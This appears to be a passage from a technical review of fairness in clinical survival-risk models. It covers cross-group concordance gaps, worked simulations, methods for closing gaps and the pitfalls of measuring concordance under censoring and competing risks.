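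Some of the laboratory data look wrong too. The average potassium is 63 mmol/L, more than ten times the normal level, and the standard deviation for calcium is about 14 times its mean. Some values may be in the wrong units or be codes for missing data. Calcium and creatinine were among the new model's most important predictors, so part of its advantage might come from how clinics recorded these tests.

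Yang and colleagues also trained a version of their model without race and ethnicity. This lowered the concordance fraction in nearly every group, and they infer that including race and ethnicity makes the model fairer for most groups. But a higher concordance fraction only means that the model ranks a group's members more accurately. By their own measure, fairness depends on the imparity, which can grow even when every group's concordance fraction rises.

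## Why a correct model can show a gap, and what closing it costs

A model that gives every patient's true risk can still have a large directional gap. If members of one group tend to die sooner than members of another, a correct model usually ranks them as higher risk. It then orders most pairs from the two groups correctly, but it misorders many of the pairs in which the member of the safer group dies first.

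### A large gap with no model error

The example below takes its numbers from a simulation by Wang and colleagues. Patient i has a risk of

Rᵢ = 0.8 × Gᵢ + Zᵢ,

where Gᵢ is 1 in group a and 0 in group b. Zᵢ is a health measure that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 in both groups. The logarithm of the patient's survival time is

log Tᵢ = −Rᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is noise that no model can predict, also normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. If time is in years, median survival is 1 year in group b and 0.45 years in group a. The model's score is the true risk, so Sᵢ = Rᵢ, and the researchers observe every death.

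To find the cross-group concordance indexes, take patient i from group a and patient j from group b. Two differences matter:

- D_S = Sᵢ − Sⱼ is positive if the model ranks the patient in a first. Its mean is 0.8 and its variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so its standard deviation is 0.71.
- D_T = log Tⱼ − log Tᵢ is positive if the patient in a dies first. It equals D_S plus the difference in noise, so its mean is 0.8, its variance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and its standard deviation is 1.

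The covariance of the two differences is the variance of D_S, 0.5, which makes their correlation 0.5 / (0.71 × 1) = 0.71. With Φ as before, let Φ₂(x, y; ρ) be the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ are below x and y. Then:

1. The patient in a dies first with probability P(D_T > 0) = Φ(0.80) = 0.788.
2. The patient in a both dies first and ranks first with probability Φ₂(1.13, 0.80; 0.71) = 0.746, where 1.13 is 0.8 / 0.71.
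3. Dividing gives xCI(a, b) = 0.746 / 0.788 = 0.95.
4. The patient in b dies first with probability 0.212, and both dies first and ranks first with probability Φ₂(−1.13, −0.80; 0.71) = 0.087.
5. Dividing gives xCI(b, a) = 0.087 / 0.212 = 0.41.

For two patients in the same group, both differences have a mean of zero. The probability that both are positive is then 1/4 + arcsin(0.71) / 2π = 3/8, and dividing by 1/2 gives a C-index of 0.75 in each group. The model therefore ranks patients equally well within each group, but its directional gap is 0.54, larger than any gap Wang and colleagues found in real data.

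The table shows what happens in 1,000 cross-group pairs.

| | Patient in a dies first | Patient in b dies first |
|---|---|---|
| Patient in a has the higher risk | 746 | 125 |
| Patient in b has the higher risk | 42 | 87 |

Group b has a low xCI because of the 125 pairs in the top right, where the patient in a really was at higher risk but happened to live longer. The model makes the same kind of mistake in the 42 pairs at the bottom left, but these are a small share of the 788 pairs in which the patient in a dies first.

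The model orders as many pairs correctly as its information allows. The noise is equally likely to favour either patient, so the patient with the higher risk dies first more than half the time, and reversing any pair would make its order less likely to be correct. The model also satisfies sufficiency exactly, because patients with the same score have the same distribution of survival times in both groups.

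### Giving the group less weight

A modeller can shrink the gap by crediting group a with less than its true extra risk of 0.8. If the credit is c, the score is c × Gᵢ + Zᵢ. The mean of D_S changes to c and nothing else changes, so

xCI(a, b) = Φ₂(c/0.71, 0.80; 0.71) / Φ(0.80),

xCI(b, a) = Φ₂(−c/0.71, −0.80; 0.71) / Φ(−0.80).

| Credit to group a | xCI(a, b) | xCI(b, a) | Directional gap | Correct cross-group orderings |
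|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (true value) | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 83% |
| 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 80% |
| 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 77% |
| 0 (group ignored) | 0.61 | 0.89 | −0.29 | 67% |

The C-index within each group is 0.75 in every row, because the credit moves all the members of group a together.

In this example, ignoring the group reverses the gap and leaves a third of the cross-group pairs in the wrong order. Leaving sex out almost eliminated the gap in the Minnesota data that Wang and colleagues analysed, but a modeller can't assume it will do so elsewhere.

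The two xCIs are equal when the model assigns 0.28 to group a, about a third of the true difference. Per 1,000 cross-group pairs, the model then correctly orders 75 more pairs in which the patient in b dies first, but 142 fewer in which the patient in a dies first.

Cutting the credit from 0.80 to 0.40 removes three quarters of the gap and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, while cutting it from 0.40 to zero lowers accuracy by another 13. The first cut loses less accuracy because small changes near the true value mostly reverse pairs of patients with similar risks, whose order was already close to chance.

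The published formula for these figures needs two corrections. Wang and colleagues derive an expression that uses only the mean and variance of the score difference among pairs with a known order of death. This difference is skewed after conditioning on who died first, not normal as they say. The error is small here, with their method giving 0.94 and 0.42 instead of 0.95 and 0.41, which helps explain why their simulations appeared to confirm the formula.

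Their score also rises with survival time, although they define the xCI for a score that rises with risk. Used as printed, their formula gives a C-index of about 0.25 within each group, as if the model ranked most pairs backwards. Reversing the sign of the score, as in the example above, fixes this.

### What changes with a yes-or-no outcome

A correct model can have a gap in its cross-group AUCs for the same reason. Suppose every patient has either an 80% or a 20% chance of a long stay, and the model predicts that chance correctly. In group a, 75 of 100 patients have the 80% chance, compared with 25 of 100 in group b.

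| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| 80% risk, long stay | 60 | 20 |
| 80% risk, short stay | 15 | 5 |
| 20% risk, long stay | 5 | 15 |
| 20% risk, short stay | 20 | 60 |

With half credit for ties, the AUC is 0.75 within each group, but xAUC(a, b) is 0.92 and xAUC(b, a) is 0.57. The gap also appears with a cut-off. If the hospital helps every patient with an 80% risk, it reaches 60 of the 65 long-stay patients in group a (92%), but only 20 of the 35 in group b (57%).

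The main difference between the two kinds of outcome concerns separation. With a yes-or-no outcome, a model that satisfies separation has no xAUC gap.

In the survival example, by contrast, a credit of 0.40 satisfies separation exactly but leaves a directional gap of 0.13. Separation holds because, among patients who die at time t, the scores in both groups are normal with mean −(log t)/2 and variance 0.125.

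This gap remains because the pairs in one direction are easier to order. When the patient in a dies first, the other patient typically lives 3.2 times as long, compared with 1.8 times when the patient in b dies first. Patients with very different survival times tend to have very different scores, so the model correctly orders a larger share of pairs when the patient in a dies first.

Separation and equal xCIs therefore conflict whenever groups differ in this way. An auditor who insists on equal xCIs would reject a model that satisfies separation, and the modeller would have to rank group a lower to pass.

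### Is such a gap unfair?

Algorithmic fairness researchers call the underlying problem infra-marginality. Error rates depend on how risk is spread across a whole group, including patients far from the margin where the decision changes. Two groups can therefore have different error rates even if every decision applies the same rule to accurate risk estimates.

The argument for leaving such a gap alone has four steps:

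- The scores are the patients' true risks.
- No other ranking based on the same information would put more pairs in the right order.
- The gap therefore comes from a difference in risk between the groups and not from the model.
- A gap that doesn't come from the model is no reason to change the model.

In practice, nobody can fully check whether scores are true risks because, as Kallus and Zhou point out, researchers see only what happened to each patient and not how likely it was. Good calibration in both groups is necessary but not sufficient, since a model that gives every member of group b the group's average risk is also calibrated.

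The claim about the best ranking is mathematically true, but only for the information the model has. Suppose a new test could predict three quarters of the variance that the survival example treats as noise. A model that used the test would have a C-index of 0.89 within each group and xCIs of 0.96 and 0.77. The gap would fall from 0.54 to 0.19 without making the ranking worse for either group. So a hospital may be able to shrink a gap by collecting better data, even if a difference in risk explains the gap.

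The last step is a moral claim, and it conflicts with another one. Wang and colleagues hold that patients with similar need should have a similar chance of being ranked correctly. A patient in group b who will die within months is harmed by waiting behind someone healthier, whether the error comes from a bad model or from chance. By their standard, the correct model in the survival example is unfair to group b.

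The harm to group b is real, but it doesn't by itself justify equalizing the xCIs. Equalizing them would make more patients in group a wait behind someone who will outlive them, which is the same harm. If every wrongly ordered pair is equally bad, equalizing does more harm than good. It makes sense only if the hospital gives extra weight to mistakes that harm group b, and the hospital would have to explain why.

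Kallus and Zhou call the assumption behind that extra weight equipoise. When the outcome is more common in one group, treating an xAUC gap as a wrong assumes that we care equally about a randomly chosen member of each group who has the outcome, even though one group has many more such members. In the yes-or-no example, 65 patients in a and 35 in b have long stays. Comparing 0.92 with 0.57 gives the two sets of patients equal weight, while the overall AUC weights each kind of pair by how often it occurs.

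Equipoise is reasonable for judging whether belonging to group b makes a hospital less likely to recognize a patient's need. It's less suitable for choosing a ranking, because it doesn't account for how many people each mistake affects.

The difference in risk may be unjust even when the model predicts it correctly. Patients in group a, for example, may die sooner because they had worse care for years. That is a poor argument for closing the gap in the survival example, because closing it would move those patients further back in the queue. In the stroke data, the models ranked white participants who had an early stroke too low more often than Black participants who did. If poorer care explains some of Black participants' higher risk, equalizing the xCIs would take preventive care away from people who had already received poorer care.

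The objection is stronger when unequal care makes a group look healthier than it is. Suppose members of group b see doctors less often, so some of their heart attacks are never recorded. Part of the apparent difference in risk is then an error in the data, like the bias in recorded stays when patients wait for a care home. A model that fits the recorded data perfectly would rank group b too low, and ranking it higher would correct the error. To tell these cases apart, the hospital needs evidence beyond the gap itself about how patients were treated and how their outcomes were recorded.

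### Finding out which kind of gap it is

A repair that makes the ranking more accurate suggests that the model was at fault. In the eight-patient example, the groups' average stays are almost the same, so a difference in average need can't explain the directional gap of 0.67. Correcting each group's average error raises A(B over A) from 3 of 9 to 8 of 9 and leaves A(A over B) at 7 of 7. In the survival example, by contrast, every change to the credit makes the cross-group ranking less accurate.

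An auditor can also estimate how large a gap to expect from a correct model. If the model predicts a survival curve for each patient, the auditor can draw a random survival time from each curve, apply the real study's follow-up pattern and calculate the xCIs. Repeating this many times gives the range of gaps that would arise if every prediction were right. An observed gap well outside that range points to an error in the model or the data. A gap inside it is consistent with a real difference in risk, although a model that lacks important information about one group could also produce it.

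### Adjusting the scores after training

Kallus and Zhou tested a repair that leaves the model alone and changes only the scores of the disadvantaged group. They replace each score s in that group with

h(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αs − 2))),

and choose α between 0 and 5 to make the two xAUCs as equal as possible. The function always rises with s, so it preserves the order of patients within the group.

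| | COMPAS (reoffending) | Framingham (heart disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC before | 0.743 | 0.771 |
| Overall AUC after | 0.730 | 0.772 |
| Lower xAUC | Black defendants, 0.60 to 0.72 | Women, 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Higher xAUC | White defendants, 0.81 to 0.72 | Men, 0.80 to 0.76 |

Accuracy in ranking Black defendants who did not reoffend against white defendants who did rose by 12 percentage points, while accuracy in ranking white defendants who did not reoffend against Black defendants who did fell by almost 10. In the heart data, men lost more accuracy than women gained, but the overall AUC hardly changed. Closing a small gap has little effect on AUC whatever the gap's cause, so this result doesn't show that the original heart model was at fault. The largest fall in AUC, from 0.798 to 0.779, was in a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, split into people under 25 and everyone older.

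Adjusting the scores has another drawback, which the AUC does not measure. With the value of α that Kallus and Zhou chose for the heart data, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.16 and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.40. Only one group's scores change, so a doctor could no longer assume that a man and a woman with the same score have the same risk. Kallus and Zhou doubt that adjustment is the right response for scores that support human decisions, and say they include it to show how much distortion equal xAUCs would require.

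### Merging the two lists

Cui and colleagues developed a more flexible repair called xOrder. It keeps the order within each group fixed and looks for the best way to merge the two lists. "Best" means the highest value of

AUC − λ × |xAUC(a, b) − xAUC(b, a)|,

where a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. The algorithm builds the merged list from the top. At each step it considers whether the next place should go to the next patient in a or the next in b, and it keeps the better partial list for each combination of patients placed so far. With λ at zero, it finds the merged list with the highest possible AUC. With other values it may miss the best list, because it discards partial lists along the way.

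The choice of merged list matters because many lists have the same gap. Cui and colleagues give an example with nine people and an original gap of 0.75. Two merged lists both reduce the gap to zero, but one has an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance, and the other has an AUC of 0.83. A hospital that checked only the gap might choose the first.

A small gap is also easy to achieve without ranking patients sensibly across groups. Cui and colleagues prove that some merged list always has a gap close to zero by inserting one group's entire list between two neighbours in the other group's list. Every patient in the inserted group, however ill, then has the same patients from the other group ranked above them and the same ones ranked below.

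The xOrder paper tests the method on predictions of death and of intensive-care stays longer than a week, using the MIMIC-III and eICU hospital databases. With linear models, xOrder and the score adjustment by Kallus and Zhou brought the xAUC gap close to zero on almost every dataset in the study. Two methods that act during training could not bring the gap down to a low level in MIMIC-III. At a given gap, xOrder's AUC generally matched or exceeded that of the other methods. The paper again reports only absolute gaps, so it's unclear which patients gained.

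A repair can also fail on new patients. Cui and colleagues found that the adjustment by Kallus and Zhou left a larger gap than xOrder did when the scores were distributed differently in the test data than in the training data. They saw this in the COMPAS data and a dataset on incomes, not in hospital data, but hospitals face a similar risk when their mix of patients changes.

xOrder is slow on large datasets. It took 23 minutes on a set of 127,564 intensive-care stays, while the score adjustment took about a second. Fitting it to an evenly spaced sample of 2,000 patients took less than a second and worked about as well.

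### Constraints during training

Another approach is to constrain the gap during training. Narasimhan and colleagues minimize the squared error, or maximize the AUC, while requiring the directional gap to be at most 0.01 in the training data. In the crime data, the protected attribute is again the percentage of Black residents.

| Prediction | Accuracy measure | Without constraint | With constraint | Gap without | Gap with |
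|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades | Squared error | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Communities' crime rates | Squared error | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Which communities have high crime | AUC | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Which online comments are toxic | AUC | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Who is an expert on a topic | AUC | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Closing the gap reduces accuracy much more in some cases than in others. For the law students, the error rose by less than 1%. Among pairs of one woman and one man, the constrained model was about equally accurate whoever had the higher grade, correctly ordering 66.6% of pairs when the woman did and 64.7% when the man did. For the crime rates, the squared error rose by a third. When the task was to rank communities with high crime above the rest, the AUC fell by 0.12.

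The search for experts is the only case in the table where accuracy improved. The unconstrained model treated gender as a strong sign of expertise and often ranked women above men regardless of their knowledge. Narasimhan and colleagues think the constraint helped by preventing overfitting, in which a model learns patterns peculiar to its training data. Overfitting is a model error, so removing it should improve accuracy. But the data covered only 48 topics, and the gap in new data was still ten times the limit set in training.

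A constraint can reduce a gap by making the better-served group worse off. In simulated data with two groups, the constraint raised accuracy in one direction, lowered it in the other, and reduced the overall AUC from 0.92 to 0.86. With three groups, a constraint on their average accuracies brought the averages closer together but lowered all three.

Maximizing the lowest accuracy instead of limiting the gap removes the incentive to make anyone worse off. For communities with high crime, this method reached the same gap of 0.04 with an AUC of 0.86 instead of 0.81. However, Wang and colleagues warn that it can reject a large overall improvement that slightly reduces the lowest accuracy.

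Another disadvantage of the constrained method for hospitals is that two patients with identical records could get different scores. The method produces a set of models and picks one at random for each use, so that the constraint holds on average. A hospital would find it hard to justify the difference to the patient who waits longer because of it.

### Fair survival forests

Zhang and Weiss built fairness into a random survival forest. Each tree in the forest repeatedly splits the patients in two, and an ordinary forest chooses the split that best separates patients with short and long survival. Their version chooses the split with the highest value of

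log(survival difference) − log(concordance imparity),

so a split scores well if it separates survival times and leaves little difference in accuracy between the groups. If the imparity is exactly zero, the split gets an infinite score and beats every other, even if it says almost nothing about survival.

On SUPPORT, the dataset of seriously ill hospital patients, the fairness term raised the C-index for women from 0.601 to 0.696 and lowered it for men from 0.802 to 0.789. The gap fell from 0.201 to 0.092, and the overall C-index rose slightly, from 0.752 to 0.762. The Brier score, which measures error in predicted probabilities, fell from 0.255 to 0.177 for women and rose from 0.089 to 0.101 for men.

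The results were similar in the study's other three datasets, which cover reoffending and cancelled subscriptions. The disadvantaged group's C-index rose by 0.06 to 0.14, while the other group's fell by less than 0.02.

These gains are surprisingly large for a change in how trees choose their splits. If they are real, the ordinary forest left information about women unused, and the repair consisted mostly of using it. But Zhang and Weiss report no confidence intervals for the gains, and the repaired forest could still rank women too low relative to men.

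The same experiments included two penalties that Keya and colleagues proposed for Cox models, one on groups' average risk scores and one on individual risk scores. On SUPPORT, the group penalty reduced the imparity from 0.175 to 0.131 and slightly raised the C-index, from 0.741 to 0.751. The individual penalty made both worse, raising the imparity to 0.191 and lowering the C-index to 0.691. So a method designed to satisfy one definition of fairness can make a model less fair by another.

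### Stroke risk and the loss of calibration

Engelhard and colleagues compared two responses to racial differences in stroke prediction: removing race from the model, as some clinicians have called for, and constraining the differences between predictions for Black and white people. Earlier work gave them reason to look beyond standard methods. According to the review *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, existing stroke models had a C-index of 0.64 to 0.69 for Black people and 0.76 for white people, and newer machine-learning methods did not improve it.

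The constrained models lost calibration within each group. The review says that closing part of the gap made this loss unavoidable, which is true if the original model was correct and the groups differ in risk. In the survival example, a credit of 0.28 equalizes the xCIs but understates the risk of everyone in group a by 0.52. Doctors who used those scores to predict survival would overestimate median survival for patients in group a by 68%.

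If the original model was wrong, ranking and calibration can improve together, as they do in the eight-patient example.

Poor calibration does more damage if doctors also use the score to decide who gets a drug, because some members of group a would wrongly fall below the treatment threshold. A hospital that wants to adjust its queue could avoid this by prescribing from the calibrated score and using the adjusted score only to decide who is seen first.

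## Other difficulties of reading concordance gaps in survival analysis

A concordance gap can result from a true difference in risk or from the way an analyst measures concordance. Two analysts with the same patients and model can report different gaps if they use different versions of the C-index, look at different lengths of follow-up, or treat deaths from other causes differently.

### Different versions of the C-index

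A Cox model gives each patient one score. Many newer models instead predict a survival curve, S(t), the patient's chance of being alive at each time t. The analyst must turn each curve into a single number or compare the curves directly. If two curves cross, that choice can change which patient ranks first.

Suppose the eight patients' figures are months of survival. The model gives A2 a 60% chance of dying in month 2 and a 40% chance of dying in month 12, which averages to 6 months, and predicts that B3 will die in month 5. A2 actually dies in month 4 and B3 in month 8, so a correct ranking would put A2 at higher risk.

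| Basis for ranking | A2 | B3 | Higher risk | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average survival | 6 months | 5 months | B3 | No |
| Risk of death by month 3 | 60% | 0% | A2 | Yes |
| Risk of death by month 6 | 60% | 100% | B3 | No |
| Chance of being alive when the first of the two dies (month 4) | 40% | 100% | A2 | Yes |

The last row uses the method of Antolini's C-index, which compares two curves at the time of the first death in each pair. If the two methods agreed on every other pair, switching to Antolini's would raise xCI(A, B) from 3/9 to 4/9 and reduce the directional gap from 0.67 to 0.56.

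In *The C-index Multiverse*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter. They trained five models on data from 1,937 patients with breast cancer, 1,125 of whom died, and calculated the C-index with ten software functions. The table compares two versions of the C-index. The first uses censoring weights, a ten-year cut-off and the restricted mean survival time, which is the average time a patient is predicted to live within a fixed period.

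| Model | C-index from restricted mean | Antolini's C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.635 | 0.632 |
| DeepSurv | 0.640 | 0.634 |
| Cox-Time | 0.641 | 0.649 |
| Random survival forest | 0.640 | 0.659 |
| DeepHit | 0.591 | 0.660 |

DeepHit, a neural network, ranks first by Antolini's version of concordance and last by the other, probably because its training rewards it for ordering pairs the way Antolini's version counts them. The Cox model's result hardly changes between the two versions because its predicted survival curves never cross.

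The largest difference between versions, 0.069, is as big as many published gaps between groups, such as the random survival forest's within-group gap of 0.040 in the stroke data. But an auditor normally uses one version for both groups, so some of the difference cancels. The choice of version distorts the gap only if it affects one group more than the other, for example because crossing curves are more common in that group. Sierra and colleagues did not compare groups, so their results show that the problem is possible but not how large it usually is. Large directional gaps, such as the 0.213 that Wang and colleagues found with a Cox model for stroke, are unlikely to come from this choice.

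Results also differ between software packages. Some functions apply censoring weights but have no cut-off time unless the user sets one, so a few late deaths can dominate the result. The Python package PySurvival replaces any C-index below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. For the eight patients, this would change an xCI(A, B) of 0.33 to 0.67 and halve the directional gap. Ties made almost no difference in the breast cancer data, even after the researchers rounded survival times to whole months, but they would matter more for a score with only a few possible values.

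### Order of death or five-year risk?

Doctors often want to know a patient's risk of dying within a fixed period, such as five years. The C-index doesn't test this directly, because it also asks who died first among patients who died within the period. The time-dependent AUC leaves those pairs out:

AUCₜ = P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ | Tᵢ ≤ t, Tⱼ > t).

The cumulative/dynamic AUC at time t compares patients who had the event by time t with patients who had not, so it is the ordinary AUC for the outcome "event by time t". A cross-group version takes the patients who had the event from group a and the patients who had not from group b.

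The two measures can favour different models. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups die within five years and the rest live much longer. All the early deaths in group a come in the first year, and those in group b come in the fourth. Everyone's five-year risk is 50%, so a correct model gives all patients the same score. A wrong model assigns a 60% risk to everyone in group a and a 40% risk to everyone in group b.

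| Who dies within five years | Cross-group pairs | Who dies first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 25 | Patient in a |
| Only the patient in a | 25 | Patient in a |
| Only the patient in b | 25 | Patient in b |
| Neither | 25 | Not counted |

The wrong model orders 50 of the 75 counted pairs correctly, so its C-index is 0.67. The correct model's C-index is 0.50, with half credit for ties. The wrong model also has a directional gap of 1 because it always ranks group a first. The five-year AUC, which uses only the 50 pairs in which exactly one patient dies, is 0.50 for both models.

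A measure is called proper if no other score based on the same information can beat the true risk. Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019), in *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, proved that the C-index lacks this property and the time-dependent AUC has it. The argument runs as follows:

1. The C-index is a weighted average, over all times s, of how well the score separates patients who have the event at s from those who have it later.
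2. At any one time s, the best score for this task is the hazard at s.
3. If patients' hazards keep the same order throughout, as in a Cox model, one ranking is best at every moment. Ranking by true five-year risk gives that same order, so it achieves the highest possible C-index.
4. If the hazards cross, no ranking is best at every moment, and the one with the highest average may differ from the ranking by five-year risk.
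5. The time-dependent AUC involves only one task, separating patients who have the event by time t from the rest. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that ranking by the true risk at t finds the most cases for any given number of false alarms. No other ranking can have a larger AUC.

In their example, the survival curves cross at the chosen time, so every patient has the same risk at that point. The true risk gets a C-index of 50%, while a Cox model gets 61.9%. Ending follow-up at the chosen time does not solve the problem, since the Cox model's C-index then rises to 67.9%.

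Blanche and colleagues trained a Cox model on each of five real datasets, and the five-year AUC was between 0.003 and 0.141 higher than the weighted C-index over all follow-up. An auditor therefore shouldn't compare a gap in one measure with a gap in the other. For the eight patients, the AUC at six months gives a directional gap of 0.25 instead of 0.67, as the xAUC did for lengths of stay.

Which measure to use depends on the decision. If doctors prescribe a drug according to five-year risk, the time-dependent AUC is the better check of ranking. If a clinic wants to see the patients who will die soonest, it should put group a first in the invented example, and the C-index correctly gives a higher score to the model that does so. When hazards cross, *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (2022) proposes a concordance measure that lets a patient's risk change over time.

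A single concordance figure for the whole follow-up period can also hide changes in accuracy over time. Devlin, Gönen and Heller (2020), in *Measuring the temporal prognostic utility of a baseline risk score*, point out that a score calculated at the start of a study may separate short-term from long-term survivors but lose its value later. If this happens sooner in one group, the concordance gap between groups will depend on how long the study lasts.

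### How much censoring could hide

Censoring weights rely on assumptions about patients who leave a study. An auditor can instead estimate how much the result would change if those assumptions were wrong. Zhang and Weiss recalculate concordance imparity twice, once assuming that every censored patient has the event on leaving (the "floor") and once assuming that none ever does (the "ceiling").

Besides its P(g) known comparisons, of which C(g) are correct, group g has I(g) comparisons whose order is unknown. If the model would get J(g) of the unknown ones right under the chosen assumption, the imparity between groups a and b becomes

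| [C(a) + J(a)] / [P(a) + I(a)] − [C(b) + J(b)] / [P(b) + I(b)] |.

The imparity stays the same if, within each group, the model is as accurate on the unknown comparisons as on the known ones. It can change most if the model gets all the unknown comparisons right in one group and all of them wrong in the other. Suppose the order is known for 80% of comparisons in each group and the model is right on 80% of those, so the observed imparity is zero. In the extreme case, one group's concordance fraction would be 0.64 + 0.20 = 0.84 and the other's 0.64, an imparity of 0.20. The true limit is lower with only two groups, because every cross-group comparison counts towards both.

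The floor and ceiling can miss such cases. For a directional gap, the auditor can instead calculate the gap for each possible order of the missing patients' deaths. For example, when B3 leaves in month 6, the gap is 0.63 if B3 dies before month 7, 0.67 if B3 dies between months 7 and 12, and 0.70 if B3 outlives A4.

Such limits are not very informative when censoring is heavy. In the Minnesota blood-test data, 72% of people were still alive when last seen, so more than half of all pairs consist of two survivors whose order of death is unknown. A cut-off time helps here too. If the auditor considers only deaths within ten years, two people who both live that long don't need to be put in order, and only people who left the study before then add uncertainty.

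The main danger is that patients leave the study for reasons linked to their survival. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, simulated this with Cox models and data in which 68 to 75% of patients were censored. They generated the event times, so they could calculate the true C-index. It fell from 0.634 when censoring was unrelated to survival to 0.609 when the link was strongest, because the models were also trained on distorted data. The usual estimates, including the weighted one, became more biased as the link grew stronger, and could make a model seem to improve when it was getting worse.

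The data can't show how strong the link is. One option is to repeat the calculation for a range of assumed strengths, as da Silva and Alvares (2026) do in *The C-index illusion*. A fairness audit should let the assumed strength differ between groups, because patients with poor insurance may leave a study for different reasons from other patients.

### Deaths from other causes

A patient who dies of cancer can't later have a stroke, so the death is a competing event for a model that predicts strokes, just as death is a competing event for discharge from hospital. Many analysts treat such patients as censored, which implies that they could still have a stroke later.

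Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, derive the size of the resulting error. Let F be the risk of the event by time t if nothing else could prevent it, which is what an analyst tries to estimate when treating competing events as censoring. Let F* be the actual risk. Then

(F − F*) / F = P(a competing event comes first | the event would otherwise happen by t).

Suppose 20% of patients in each group would have a stroke within ten years if they didn't die of something else. Among those patients, 10% in group a and 40% in group b would die of another cause first. The actual risks are therefore 18% and 12%, but a model that ignores deaths from other causes predicts 20% for both groups. A stroke clinic that used these predictions would give group b too many places. A more flexible model would not help unless it accounted for the other deaths.

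Da Silva and Alvares studied personal loans, where early repayment prevents a default. Treating early repayment as censoring raised the estimated share of loans that default within a year from 20.0% to 22.2%. The overestimate was 0.2 percentage points for the safest class of loans and 3.9 points for the riskiest, so the error can differ considerably between groups.

The choice also changes which pairs are comparable. Suppose the event for the eight patients is a stroke and B3 dies of cancer in month 6. If the auditor treats B3 as censored, xCI(A, B) is 3 of 8, as before. If the auditor counts B3 as never having a stroke, A3 and A4 both count as having strokes earlier than B3, which adds two comparable pairs. The model gave B3 the higher risk in both, so xCI(A, B) falls to 3 of 10 and the directional gap grows from 0.63 to 0.70.

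The second method suits a service that aims to prevent as many strokes as possible. It also moves a group with many deaths from other causes down the queue, which may be unjust if those deaths are due to poor care. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) describes versions of the C-index and the time-dependent AUC for competing events, and warns that the inconsistencies of the ordinary C-index also affect them.

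### Small groups and confidence intervals

An xCI can use thousands of pairs and still be imprecise, because every pair may include one of the same few patients. Suppose 20 patients in group a have the event, and the auditor compares each with 1,000 patients in group b who don't, making 20,000 pairs. If the model orders 75% of them correctly and the auditor treats the pairs as independent, the 95% confidence interval extends only 0.006 either way. The correct interval extends about 0.1 either way, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20 patients.

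For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual solution is DeLong's method. It has three steps:

1. For each of the m patients with the outcome, find the share of patients without it who score lower.
2. For each of the n patients without the outcome, find the share of patients with it who score higher.
3. Divide the variance of the first set of shares by m and the variance of the second by n, then add the results. The square root of this sum is the standard error.

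For the eight patients, with a stay of 7 days or more as the outcome, xAUC(B, A) is 0.75. The shares are 0.5 and 1 for B3 and B4, and 1 and 0.5 for A1 and A2. Each set has a variance of 0.125, so the standard error is √(0.125/2 + 0.125/2) = 0.35. The interval would extend 0.69 either side of 0.75, which is too wide to be useful. For xAUC(A, B), the model orders every pair correctly, so all the shares are 1 and the method gives a standard error of zero. This is wrong for four patients, and it can happen in any small group that a model ranks perfectly.

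The two xAUCs use different patients, so the variance of the gap between them is the sum of their variances. Adding the variances doesn't work for survival times, because the same patient can contribute to both xCIs. For example, A3 contributes to both by dying before B4 but after B2.

The bootstrap handles this overlap. The auditor resamples the patients in each group with replacement, keeping each group's original size, and recalculates the censoring weights, both xCIs and the gap. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives an approximate confidence interval. For example, one sample might contain A1 twice, A3 and A4, along with B2, B3 twice and B4. The model correctly orders 6 of the 11 pairs in which the patient from A dies first and all 5 in which the patient from B does, so the gap in this sample is 0.45 instead of 0.67.

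When bootstrapping the gap, the auditor should resample patients rather than pairs, because resampling pairs wrongly treats them as independent. The auditor should also keep the sign of the gap, because the bootstrap interval for an absolute gap, or for concordance imparity, will usually lie above zero even if the model is fair.

Another common mistake is to judge a gap by whether the two groups' confidence intervals overlap. If two independent estimates each have a margin of error of 0.05, their difference has a margin of about 0.07. A gap of 0.08 is therefore statistically significant, even though the two intervals overlap.

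These intervals describe one trained model, and training it again on other patients could change the gap further. When Sierra and colleagues tested their five models on different fifths of the breast cancer data, the order of the models changed from one fifth to another.

### Good ranking with the wrong survival times

A model can rank patients perfectly and still misstate one group's survival. Suppose everyone in group b has a five-year risk of death between 20% and 40%, and everyone in group a has a risk below 10%. If a model halves every risk in group b, those patients still rank above everyone in group a and in the same order among themselves. Every concordance figure stays the same, but nearly everyone in group b now falls below a treatment threshold of 20%.

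Zhang and Weiss add a calibration test for this reason. They compare predicted and observed events in ten bins per group, and call the model fair if the differences are not statistically significant in any group. This rule is too lenient for small groups, where even a large error may not be significant.

Lillelund and colleagues argue that survival researchers rely far too heavily on the C-index. They reviewed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% did not fully match their measures to their aims and their assumptions about censoring. One of the papers set out to predict how long patients with leukaemia would survive but reported only Harrell's C. The 72% combines two faults, a measure that doesn't fit the aim and a failure to state or correct for assumptions about censoring. It therefore doesn't show how often the C-index was the wrong choice.

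Da Silva and Alvares tested the argument on published models from outside medicine, in July 2026. They rebuilt models that predict when hard drives fail, when borrowers default and when users leave a website, and registered five hypotheses in advance. The results were mixed:

- The hard-drive model had a C-index of 0.96 but failed a calibration test. It predicted that 12.4% of drives would fail within three years, and 14.6% did. This test used the same data as the training.
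- For loans, the model with the slightly better C-index (0.656 against 0.650) had the worse Brier score (0.547 against 0.481). With only two models to compare, this reversal was not statistically significant. In the other two fields, the C-index and the Brier score put the models in the same order.
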